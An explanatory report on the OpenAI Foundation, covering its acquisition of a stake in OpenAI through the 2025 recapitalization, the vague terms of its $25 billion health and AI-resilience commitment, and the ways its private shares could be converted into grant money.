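# The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience

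## How OpenAI's nonprofit came to own a large share of the company

The OpenAI Foundation is the American nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, and owns a large share of the company. On 28 October 2025 the Foundation announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for helping society withstand the risks of AI. The money is to come from the Foundation's stock in the company, which it received that same day and which was then worth about $130 billion on paper. How reliable the commitment is depends a good deal on how a small research charity came to hold that stock, and on what came with it.

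The name OpenAI refers to two organisations. The nonprofit, founded in 2015, was called OpenAI, Inc. until it was renamed the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation) in October 2025. The business, OpenAI Group PBC (the company), builds and sells the AI models.

### A research lab that lived on donations

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. It deliberately had no investors. OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and promised to share any patents with the world. Musk, Altman, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud business and several others together committed $1 billion, but the lab expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

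OpenAI seems to have received much less than $1 billion. Nine years later, OpenAI (2024) put its cash donations at $137 million, less than a third of that from Musk. Amazon added $1.8 million in computing credits and discounts, and the cloud services of Microsoft and Google added at least $50 million each, for a total of roughly $240 million. Comparing this with the $1 billion is a little unfair, since the lab had said it would not need the full sum soon and turned to investors after little more than three years. The gap is still worth remembering when judging later commitments.

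### Capped profits

The lab changed its mind about investors because its leaders had come to think that better AI would need far more computing power than donors would ever pay for. They estimated that reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, would cost around $10 billion.

In March 2019 they therefore set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn a return from it up to a limit, and everything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. For first-round investors the limit was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI (2019) expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. If a $10 million investment in the first round returned $5 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

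The nonprofit's board also governed the new arm. Every investor and employee signed an agreement putting OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles, before their financial stake. Only a minority of board members could hold such stakes at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

The for-profit arm first raised a little over $100 million, then $1 billion from Microsoft. Most of the staff moved to it, and the nonprofit shrank. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, an Associated Press report, used the nonprofit's tax filings to show that its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million in grants. By then the nonprofit had very little money, but its board had legal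 control of one of the world's fastest-growing companies, and it had a claim on any future profits.

### The plan to end nonprofit control, and its reversal

In November 2023, the board used its power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but he was back within days. According to Axios' *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation* (2025), Altman had been considering a change of structure ever since, and the soaring cost of running ChatGPT was a further reason.

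In December 2024, OpenAI set out its plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. It needed more capital than it had imagined, and investors at that scale wanted, in its words, "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company, such as the clothing maker Patagonia, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. The duty is fairly loose. As The News International pointed out, the law requires a board only to "balance" mission and profit, which does not guarantee that the mission takes priority.

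Under the plan, the nonprofit would give up its power over the company, and the new corporation would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would receive shares in the corporation at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would become a well-funded grantmaker and hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science.

Musk, who had left the board in 2018 and now ran a rival AI company, was already suing OpenAI. Meta, another competitor, urged California's attorney general to block the change. Both had a competitive interest in stopping it, but nonprofit groups and legal critics with no AI business also objected. The attorneys general of Delaware and California were both examining the plan.

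On 5 May 2025 the board backed down and agreed that the nonprofit would continue to control the business, as it had since 2019. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

OpenAI kept the rest of the plan, under which the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation and ordinary stock would replace the capped returns. In a letter to employees, Altman argued that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but made less sense in a world with many strong competitors. He did not specify in the letter how much of the company the nonprofit would own. In a later statement, before the deal closed, OpenAI said the stake would be worth more than $100 billion.

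### What the Foundation received

The deal closed on 28 October 2025. OpenAI calls it a recapitalization, meaning that holders of the old profit-sharing interests exchanged them for ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares at closing, worth approximately $130 billion. That values the whole company at about $500 billion. Microsoft's 27% stake, which Fortune (2025) put at around $135 billion, implies the same total.

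| Holder at closing | Share of the company | Value if the whole is worth $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | about 27% | about $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to receive more shares later if the company's share price rises far enough. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, described a November 2026 funding round that valued the whole company at two and a half times the 2025 figure.

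The nonprofit exchanged its old claim on OpenAI's profits for a 26% stake, and the two pay off in very different circumstances. Under the caps, the nonprofit was last to be paid. It would have received little unless OpenAI became enormously profitable, and then it would have received most of any further profits. As an ordinary shareholder, it gets 26 cents of every dollar that goes to shareholders, whether profits are small or large. The less likely one thinks enormous profits are, the better the trade looks for the nonprofit.

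Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* relays an argument by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz that a deal at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. The nonprofit was selling its claim on the trillions that success with AGI would bring, and he thought such success likely enough to matter. OpenAI pointed in reply to the warrant, which gives back some of that upside. The dispute depends on the odds and value of that success, which nobody can estimate with any confidence. The most one can say is that the $130 billion was negotiated, and that serious people thought the nonprofit should have received about twice as much.

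Microsoft held slightly more of the company than the Foundation did, but only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. This power comes with Class N stock, a special class that only the Foundation holds. So the Foundation should in principle be able to sell ordinary shares to pay for grants and still choose the company's board.

Critics doubt that this power means much in practice. At closing, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of California nonprofits, wondered in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the control "illusory" because, he argued, the nonprofit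 had never imposed its values on the business. That goes slightly too far, since the nonprofit's board fired Altman in 2023, though his quick return gives Weissman's argument some support.

### What kind of charity it is

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity under US tax law, like Harvard University, and not a private foundation, like the Gates Foundation. A private foundation is a charity typically funded by one family or company, and it must generally pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year. Public charities have no such minimum.

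The Foundation does have to file a Form 990, the annual return in which a public charity reports its assets, grants and pay. The New York Times obtained the 2025 return in December 2026, and the excerpt in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) takes its headline figure from that filing. These returns are the best regular evidence of what the Foundation does with its money, but they arrive late. The public first saw the restructured nonprofit's finances more than a year after the restructuring.

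### Why two attorneys general had a say

A business can usually reorganise itself if its owners agree. A charity has no owners who would sue if its directors gave up its property for too little, so American states make their attorneys general responsible for challenging such deals.

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity", since OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the original plan broke, and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on the finances. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had a claim to oversight because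 OpenAI has its headquarters in California, and he supervises charitable assets there even when the charity that holds them is incorporated elsewhere.

Both attorneys general let the deal proceed on conditions, mainly that the nonprofit keep control of the company and that safety decisions put the mission first. Jennings issued a formal statement of no objection. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October, the day before the deal closed. Bonta's consent depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told his office, including its assurance that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit. Neither Jennings's announcement nor the California memorandum gives a value for the profit claim that the nonprofit surrendered, so an outsider cannot use them to settle the argument over the 26% stake.

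Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, counted 20 concessions that the two offices had won from OpenAI. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) described the outcome as still contrary to the nonprofit's charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

### The announcement

The $25 billion commitment became public on the day the deal closed. Bret Taylor, who chaired the boards of both the Foundation and the company, announced it in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), along with the completed recapitalization and the nonprofit's new name. He wrote that the Foundation would "initially focus on a $25B commitment" in health and AI resilience.

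The $25 billion commitment looks manageable next to the nonprofit's new $130 billion shareholding, since it is a little under a fifth of that amount. But it is more than 3,000 times what the nonprofit gave away in 2024, and the nonprofit started 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

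## What the announcement says and what it leaves out

Taylor's announcement on 28 October 2025 was mainly about OpenAI's new corporate structure. It covered the $25 billion commitment in one sentence and two bullet points, a little over a hundred words. OpenAI and the Foundation have restated the commitment several times since, with small differences each time.

### The original wording

Taylor's phrase "initially focus on" is odd for a commitment. He did not write that the Foundation would spend, grant or pay $25 billion. "Initially" could mean either that $25 billion is only a start or that the Foundation may later focus on something else.

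Under "Health and curing diseases", the Foundation would pay for work that speeds up medical breakthroughs, so that everyone could benefit from faster diagnosis, better treatments and cures. Taylor said it would start with open health datasets and funding for scientists. The datasets are the most concrete item in the passage. The Foundation followed up on them in September 2026, when *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants to create and preserve scientific data for researchers.

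Under "Technical solutions to AI resilience", Taylor gave an analogy instead of examples. He said the internet needed a whole cybersecurity industry to protect power grids, hospitals, banks and individuals, and that AI now needs "a parallel resilience layer". He described resilience as maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks, which would cover almost anything a funder might do about AI.

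Altman and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba went further in a livestream that OpenAI (2025) held the same day. Altman described a commitment to "use AI to help cure disease" by generating data, "using a lot of compute" and giving grants to scientists, and to support AI resilience. Taylor had not mentioned computing power. Altman added that the Foundation would fund other things over time, which suggests that he, at least, saw the $25 billion as a start.

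Zaremba explained the cybersecurity analogy by describing the internet's early days, when people were afraid to type in their credit card numbers and phoned each other with warnings to disconnect when a computer virus was spreading. He said people now keep their life savings online because an industry of security companies protects them. He wanted the Foundation to help a similar industry develop around AI. His main example of a risk was an engineered pandemic. OpenAI can stop its own models from answering dangerous questions about viruses, but someone could use another company's model, so society also needs to be able to respond quickly to an outbreak. He also named mental health and job losses as risks.

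In the same livestream, Altman used the word "commitments" about the company's data centres. These came to about $1.4 trillion, which he called a "total financial obligation". He then described a much bigger plan, to add a gigawatt of computing capacity every week, but called it an aspiration, saying "we're not committing to this yet". So Altman distinguished between commitments and hopes, and he put the $25 billion among the commitments. But the company was building its data centres with named partners, such as chip makers and cloud providers, who expect payment, while he named nobody to whom the Foundation would owe the $25 billion.

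People at OpenAI soon described the purpose of the money differently. In his written summary of the livestream, Altman defined AI resilience as everything that could help society through the transition to AGI, including "economic impact". At a members' event that OpenAI (2025) posted online on 31 October, the host said the $25 billion was for scientific discovery, health care breakthroughs and "positive economic impact", and left out resilience. At the same event, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said of the Foundation, "we don't know exactly how it's going to operate yet".

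### How the wording changed

In February 2026, OpenAI was still using Taylor's sentence, almost word for word, as a heading on its web page about the Foundation. Taylor made the first substantive addition on 24 March 2026, in his *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. He wrote that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, including "early investments toward our previously announced $25 billion commitment".

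That sentence confirmed that the $25 billion commitment still stood after five months, and limited it to life sciences and AI resilience. The $1 billion also covered jobs and the economy, and community programmes. Taylor thus seems to have removed economic impact from the commitment after Altman and the event's host had included it.

The next restatement came on 1 June 2026, in a footnote to *Resilience in the age of AI*. Zaremba, who was by then running the resilience programme, wrote that the Foundation "expects to invest" $25 billion in the two areas "in the years ahead".

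The Foundation seems to use expectation, "commitment" and "goal" interchangeably when it describes the smaller sum. In March Taylor wrote that it "expects to invest" at least $1 billion over the next year. Later that spring, the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, a post about its community grants, called the same $1 billion a "commitment". In August the Foundation called it a "goal" in a recruitment post. This loose usage makes it less likely that the weaker wording in Zaremba's footnote is a retreat, though it also means the original word "commitment" offers less assurance.

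By 1 October 2026 the $25 billion figure no longer appeared on the OpenAI Foundation's home page. The page listed "three initial priority programs": Life Sciences and Curing Diseases, AI Resilience, and Civil Society and Philanthropy. The first two are part of the commitment; the third is newer and falls outside it. A link near the top of the page led to Taylor's March note, which restates the commitment in full, so the figure's absence from the home page doesn't show that the Foundation had dropped it.

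### The missing terms

In October 2025, Taylor left out several details that someone would need in order to check, in ten years' time, whether the Foundation had kept its word. The table gives an illustrative example of what each missing term could look like. Nobody at OpenAI has proposed these examples.

| Missing term | What a complete version could look like | Supplied since? |
|---|---|---|
| End date | Recipients have the full $25 billion by the end of 2035 | No; only "in the years ahead" |
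| Yearly minimum | At least $1.5 billion paid out every year | No; the $1 billion goal is for one year and includes other programmes |
| Split between the areas | At least $10 billion for each | No |
| Rule for what counts | Cash grants count; computing credits, investments and salaries do not | In part; Taylor left out jobs and community work |
| Inflation and share price | The sum rises with inflation and does not fall with the share price | No |
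| Progress reports | A yearly list of the grants that count, with a running total | No |
| Consequence of a shortfall | Any unpaid balance goes to an independent charity | No |

The most important omission is an end date, because without one the Foundation cannot miss a deadline. Fortune (2026) pointed out in March that the commitment had no time frame, and the phrase "in the years ahead" does not set one. Spread evenly over ten years, $25 billion is $2.5 billion a year, which would make the Foundation a very large funder of science. Over fifty years, it is $500 million a year. Either schedule would be consistent with everything Taylor, Altman and Zaremba have said.

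Mowshowitz had also objected to the size of the Foundation's stake, but in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025), written within days of the announcement, he accepted that $25 billion was "real money" that could make a difference if the Foundation spent it soon. He thought it would count for much less if it became "a de facto endowment spent down over a long time".

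The commitment has no end date. A yearly minimum would partly make up for that, but the commitment doesn't have one either. The closest thing to a minimum is the March goal of $1 billion, which covers only one year. At that rate, the Foundation would take more than 25 years to reach $25 billion for health and AI resilience, because some of the $1 billion is for jobs and community work.

Nobody outside the Foundation knows how it will divide the money between disease and resilience, and it may not have decided. Mowshowitz presumed that about $12 billion would go to resilience, which is about half the total. *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026), an interview with Zaremba, has a subheading about the Foundation's "$25 billion 'AI resilience' bet", as if resilience were getting all of it.

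#### What would count

Without a rule for what counts, the Foundation could reach $25 billion in very different ways. Computing power is the clearest example, since Altman mentioned it on the first day. Suppose a laboratory receives $10 million in credits for OpenAI's models, and providing them costs the company $3 million. The Foundation might record $10 million, $3 million or nothing, depending on who paid for the credits and how it chose to count them. Mowshowitz expected much of the health money to "fall right back into OpenAI" in a similar way. His only evidence was the Foundation's earlier, much smaller fund for nonprofits, which he thought had worked like that. A rule excluding purchases from OpenAI would address his concern.

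Achiam said at the October event that the Foundation would be able to draw on the company's staff, technology and intellectual property while it was getting started. The Foundation could also put a dollar value on that help and add it to the total, or leave it out. The same is true of its own spending on salaries and offices, which will grow. In August it was hiring for more than 20 roles.

The word "invest" is also ambiguous. Charities often use it to mean "give", and Taylor and Zaremba probably did too. But a foundation can also buy shares in a small drug company and sell them later at a profit. If it bought shares for $100 million and sold them for $150 million, it would be hard to say how much it had spent on curing disease.

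The boundaries of the two areas are also unclear, and the Foundation has already funded work near them. Makanju's *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* (2026) launched the third programme with $100 million for the Common Health Coalition, an American health collaborative. The coalition will use AI tools to find patients who have dropped out of care, and its first goal is to double hepatitis C cure rates in four states. A good drug has existed for more than a decade, but two-thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated.

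Helping patients get an existing drug is a very direct way to cure disease, and it fits the October 2025 promise that everyone should benefit from better treatments and cures. Yet this work belongs to Civil Society and Philanthropy, which is outside the two areas. In March the Foundation had renamed its health programme from Health and Curing Diseases to Life Sciences and Curing Diseases, to reflect a focus on biology and medical research. Such help would probably have counted under the old name, but it probably does not under the new one.

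It is similarly unclear whether spending on jobs counts as resilience. In his second footnote Zaremba called AI's economic effects "part of the broader AI resilience agenda", but added that the Foundation was handling them as a separate programme because the economic transition was so large. A day later, Heath listed $250 million for "economic futures" among the first signs that the $25 billion commitment was getting under way. If we go by Taylor's March note, that was a mistake, though an understandable one, since Altman had originally included economic impact. The hepatitis and jobs programmes total $350 million, which may or may not count towards the commitment depending on how strictly it is defined.

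#### Prices, reports and shortfalls

Inflation makes a slow schedule worse. If prices rise by 3% a year, $25 billion paid in equal instalments over 25 years will buy what about $17 billion buys today, compared with about $21 billion if it is paid over ten years.

The share price could matter much more. If Taylor had promised a fifth of the Foundation's stake instead of a fixed sum, the amount would have more than doubled by November 2026, along with the company's reported valuation. A fixed sum protects recipients if the shares fall, provided the Foundation treats it as fixed. Neither Taylor in March nor Zaremba in June said what would happen if the shares fell.

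Taylor promised in March to share updates on each area of work. The Foundation has regularly announced new grants since then, but these announcements do not amount to a progress report on the $25 billion. Trefethen's *AI for Alzheimer's* (2026) introduced the first health grants in April but did not relate them to that commitment. The August recruitment post said the Foundation was "well on [its] way" to the $1 billion but did not mention the larger sum.

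The Foundation's 2025 tax return showed about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations, according to a New York Times report excerpted on Slashdot. The Foundation has separately said that it gave $40.5 million to 208 community groups in December 2025, from a fund that predates the commitment. So nearly all of its 2025 grants seem to have been for something else, though readers can only find this out by comparing the two documents.

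Taylor set out no consequence for a shortfall. Without an end date or a rule for what counts toward the $25 billion, it would be hard to say when one had occurred. Whether the law could impose a consequence is a separate question.

This vagueness is partly defensible, because the Foundation had hardly any staff in October 2025. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the audience at the OpenAI event that it was about "day three", and said the board would look for people with experience of running large nonprofits. A charity that fixed its yearly budgets before hiring anyone who knew the field might well waste a lot of money. That is a good reason to have postponed the split and the yearly minimum, but a weaker one for leaving out an end date, even a distant one, or for not saying whether computing credits count. It has also become weaker over time, because both programmes have had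 heads since the spring of 2026.

### Whether disease research fits the mission

Some critics objected to what the money was for. Many of OpenAI's early supporters thought its mission was mainly to prevent a disaster. Mowshowitz was happy to see the Foundation do health research but called it "a generally worthy cause that is highly off mission". He complained that the Foundation would start by developing and spreading AI for medicine, which would bring OpenAI business and good publicity but do nothing to make AGI safer.

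He also criticized the AI resilience part, writing that Altman's definition was "infinitely broad" and could cover anything from vital technical safety research to ordinary charity. He guessed that most of the money would go toward reducing everyday harms, which is worthwhile, and little toward the dangers of AI smarter than people.

Taylor did not mention these critics in his March note, but he did answer them. He described "two dimensions" of the Foundation's work: using AI to solve humanity's hardest problems and preparing society for the new challenges that AI brings. On this view, curing Alzheimer's disease would be part of the mission itself, because it would be an example of AGI benefiting humanity.

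This is hard to fault as a reading of the mission's words, since "benefits all of humanity" surely includes better medicine. Trefethen and Mahajan also have a reasonable case that the benefits will not arrive unaided. They argue that AI has moved fastest in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can check a result without collecting new data. Medicine needs new observations, and no single institution has enough reason to pay for some of the most useful datasets. If they are right, a nonprofit that wants AI to cure diseases should be buying data, because drug companies will not buy all of it.

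Mowshowitz's objection is better understood as one about priorities. Governments and many other charities already fund medical research, while few large funders work on keeping very capable AI under control. OpenAI is also helping to create the problem of controlling such AI. Someone who thinks the danger is serious will want the nonprofit in charge of OpenAI to deal with it first. They can accept that health research is within the mission and still think it a poor use of the first $25 billion.

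Taylor's two dimensions are too broad to help with that choice. By September 2026 the Foundation was also posting about weather forecasts for smallholder farmers. A definite split would at least let both sides see how much the Foundation was putting towards the risks. That alone would not satisfy Mowshowitz. Even with a presumed $12 billion for resilience, he expected most of the work to be useful but unlikely to decide whether AGI goes well.

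## How shares in OpenAI could become $25 billion in grants

Almost everything the Foundation owns is stock in OpenAI, which does not yet trade on any exchange. Scientists and hospitals need cash, so before the Foundation can give away $25 billion, it has to sell shares for that amount or borrow against them. Its shares are valued at roughly eleven times the commitment, so it can easily afford it at today's prices, but finding enough buyers at the right time looks harder.

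### What the Foundation owned at the end of 2025

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. It ended the year with about $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to the New York Times report of 1 December 2026 on its Form 990, excerpted on Slashdot. The total of $167 billion is more than Harvard or the Gates Foundation has.

The equity figure of $140.2 billion is about $10 billion higher than the one OpenAI gave at closing, two months earlier. If the Foundation still held 26%, the whole company would be worth about $539 billion. Valuing a private company always involves some judgement, so the gap isn't alarming, but nobody had offered $140.2 billion for the shares.

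The $26.8 billion is almost certainly the value of the warrant. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, describes the Foundation's holdings as shares and warrants, and OpenAI's 26% figure did not include the warrants.

### The warrant

The warrant pays off only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in October 2040. That requires average growth of nearly 17% a year. At closing, a tenfold rise in the share price would have valued the company at about $5 trillion. OpenAI has issued more shares since, so the company would now have to be worth more than that to reach the same share price.

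OpenAI says the Foundation receives more shares the further the share price is above a set level when the warrant expires. It doesn't give the level or the number of shares, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the warrant covers 100 million shares, the set level is $1,000, and OpenAI settles the warrant in stock.

- If the share price in 2040 is $1,000, the Foundation gets nothing.
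- At $2,000, it gains $1,000 on each of the 100 million shares. That is $100 billion, which it receives as 50 million shares.
- At $4,000, it gains $300 billion and receives 75 million shares.

OpenAI promises only "significant additional equity", and Mowshowitz objected at the time that nobody outside could tell what "significant" meant. That is still true.

The warrant would give the Foundation no stock at today's price, but it could still be worth $26.8 billion because it may yield stock later. A 10% chance of receiving $268 billion of stock is worth $26.8 billion on average, before any discount for the long wait. The warrant could matter a great deal to the Foundation in the 2040s, but it is unlikely to pay for any grants before then. The $140.2 billion figure is therefore a better measure of what the Foundation had available for its commitment than the $167 billion figure.

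### What the stake is worth now

OpenAI's valuation has risen a good deal since the period covered by the tax return. In March 2026 investors committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In September the company sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but demand fell short. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*, OpenAI cut the target to at most $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. It had received about $11 billion by early November and was still trying to raise the rest on 1 December.

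AI-linked stocks fell sharply on 30 October, after a week in which investors questioned whether spending on data centres and chips would pay off, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). Dina (2026) wrote in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that some investors had reduced their commitments to OpenAI during the sell-off.

Each time the company issues new shares, the Foundation's percentage shrinks, which is called dilution. If the $852 billion includes the new money, the March investors received 122/852 of the company, or 14.3%. Everyone else kept 85.7% of their previous percentage, so the Foundation went from 26% to about 22.3%. The table continues the calculation through the autumn round and then through a hypothetical fall in the price.

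| Stage | Value of the company | Foundation's percentage | Value of its shares | $25 billion as a share of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing, October 2025 | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion | 19% |
| After the March 2026 round | $852 billion | 22.3% | $190 billion | 13% |
| After the autumn 2026 round, if it raises $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | 21.9% | $274 billion | 9% |
| After a 50% fall from there | $625 billion | 21.9% | $137 billion | 18% |
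| After a 90% fall instead | $125 billion | 21.9% | $27 billion | 91% |

The percentages after closing are estimates that assume investors paid in everything they committed and OpenAI issued no other shares. It probably did issue others, for instance to staff, so the true percentages may be somewhat lower. Sources also disagree on whether the latest valuation of $1.25 trillion includes the new money. It does in the Financial Times account relayed by *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*, but not in AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). If AiSeek is right, the Foundation's shares are worth $4 billion or $5 billion more.

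If OpenAI lost half its value, the Foundation's shares would be worth roughly what they were in October 2025, when $25 billion already looked affordable. The company's value would have to drop by about 91%, to around $114 billion, for the shares to be worth less than $25 billion.

Such a collapse is unlikely but possible. OpenAI made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Radar Digital also cites an estimate from The Information that the company could burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. A company that spends money this quickly needs investors to keep funding it. If they stopped, its share price could fall much further than a profitable company's would.

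#### Dilution and control

Dilution does not make the Foundation poorer when new investors pay a fair price, because the cash they add to the company offsets the Foundation's smaller percentage. The Foundation would lose value if OpenAI issued shares for free. According to УНН's *OpenAI пропонує передати адміністрації Трампа 5% акцій* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report from July, OpenAI proposed giving 5% of its shares to the US government. If the company issued those shares for free, the Foundation's stake would fall from 21.9% to 20.8%. At the autumn valuation, it would lose about $14 billion, more than half the size of its commitment.

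The Foundation controls the company through its Class N stock, regardless of what percentage of the company it owns. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the company generally needs the Foundation's written approval before it can create other shares that vote on directors. The Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any material weakening of its Class N rights. Selling ordinary shares is not among the events that require this notice.

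The Foundation could sell $25 billion of shares at the autumn price and still appoint the same directors, though its stake in the company would fall from about 21.9% to 19.9%. Fear of losing control is therefore not a good reason for it to keep its shares.

### Ways to raise the money

#### Selling before a listing

Private companies often let shareholders sell at set times to buyers the company has approved. OpenAI has done this mainly for its employees, whom rivals such as Meta were trying to hire away with enormous salaries (Fortune, 2025). In October 2025, current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. Value the Markets' *OpenAI now worth $500 billion* names the buyers as Thrive Capital, Dragoneer, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX.

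The Foundation could not have joined that sale, which took place a few weeks before it received its shares. It could ask to join a later one, and should get permission fairly easily because it appoints the company's directors. How much it could sell would depend on demand from buyers. Raising $25 billion would take almost four sales the size of October's, even if no employees sold shares. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put sales by staff of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic at a combined $14 billion.

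Large investors have found their own ways to sell. In *Thrive Capital's first investor letter shows how completely OpenAI has come to define the firm*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in August that Thrive was selling part of its stake in OpenAI. Lightspeed, another investor, was raising a new fund to buy holdings in OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies from one of its existing funds. In *Lightspeed's continuation fund*, Dina (2026) gave the target as $600 million for all five holdings, a small fraction of $25 billion.

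Private sales could probably cover the early years. Spread over ten years, the commitment comes to $2.5 billion a year, much less than employees sold in a single transaction. The bigger problem is that the Foundation would be competing with the company for the same investors. That would hardly have mattered in March, when investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI. But in the autumn OpenAI wanted $30 billion and had received $11 billion by early November, so any money investors spent on the Foundation's shares might have reduced what the company raised. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would feel that conflict strongly. No sale by the Foundation has come to light.

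#### Getting cash from the company

The company could buy shares back from the Foundation. This would avoid the search for outside buyers, but a company that is losing money would first have to raise the cash from investors, who might not like their money going straight to another shareholder. The price would also be awkward to settle, because many of the same people would be responsible for getting a good deal for both the charity and the company.

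Dividends would be fairer to the other shareholders but far more expensive. Every ordinary share receives the same dividend, so the company would have to pay out about $4.6 billion for the Foundation to receive $1 billion. Paying the Foundation $25 billion this way would take about $114 billion, more than three times the $35 billion of revenue OpenAI expects for 2026. Dividends could become a serious source of money if the company is very profitable in the 2030s. So far, neither a buyback from the Foundation nor a dividend has become public.

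Under the California memorandum, the company must give the Foundation staff, AI models, research and operational support free of charge, as far as the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This support could keep the Foundation's running costs low and leave more money for grants, but it can't replace cash for a university, except where the university wants OpenAI's products.

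#### Borrowing

The Foundation could borrow against its shares. It would get cash without selling them and would still benefit if their price rose. But lenders usually advance only part of what the security is worth, and they are warier of shares they can't sell quickly. If the price fell, a lender might demand more shares or early repayment, perhaps when nobody wanted to buy them.

The Foundation also has no large regular income from which to pay interest. At 7%, a $1 billion loan would cost $70 million a year, so the Foundation would eventually have to sell shares anyway. Borrowing makes most sense as a way to fund the first grants before a listing, with the loan repaid afterward. This would suit the Foundation's position in 2026 quite well, but there is no public sign that it has borrowed for this purpose.

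#### Giving the shares themselves

The Foundation could give shares to its grantees instead of selling them first. A rich university with its own investment office might be happy to hold them, but a small laboratory that has to pay its staff next month would need to find a buyer and would lose money if the price fell before it did. The Foundation has announced its grants in dollars, and none is known to consist of shares.

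#### Selling after a listing

Once OpenAI's stock trades on an exchange, the Foundation will no longer have to arrange a special deal each time it needs money. The listing date therefore matters to the commitment, and it keeps moving. OpenAI confirmed on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted draft paperwork to the US securities regulator. By September it had ruled out listing that year, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* reported on 1 December that the new target was the first half of 2027. Anthropic had listed on 19 November, so the market was not closed to AI companies in general.

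Existing shareholders usually have to agree not to sell for a period after a listing, often six months. If OpenAI lists in spring 2027 on those terms, the Foundation could not start selling until the autumn, unless it sells some shares in the offering itself. After that, insider trading law would still restrict when it could sell, because its directors have confidential information about the company. Investors might also take a large sale by the controlling shareholder as a bad sign.

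The Foundation can manage these problems if it sells gradually. At the autumn valuation, raising $2.5 billion a year would mean selling less than 1% of its shares annually. If the listing goes ahead and the price holds up, the Foundation will find it hard to blame slow giving on a lack of cash.

### Where the cash for 2026 came from

By early December 2026, the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网. The payments are many times the $14 million it had at the start of 2025, so it has since obtained more cash, but the source is not public.

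Taylor wrote in March that the recapitalization had given the Foundation access to "significant resources". He also announced that it had hired Robert Kaiden, who had held senior roles at Deloitte and Twitter, as chief financial officer. He did not explain how the Foundation would turn its shares into cash. A Foundation spokesperson later said only that the shares would support its mission.

According to the tax return, the equity and share rights account for all of the $167 billion, to within rounding, so any cash the Foundation held at the end of 2025 was small by comparison. But the rounding could leave out a few hundred million dollars, enough to cover much of what the Foundation has paid since. It might equally have sold shares privately, borrowed money or received a donation from the company.

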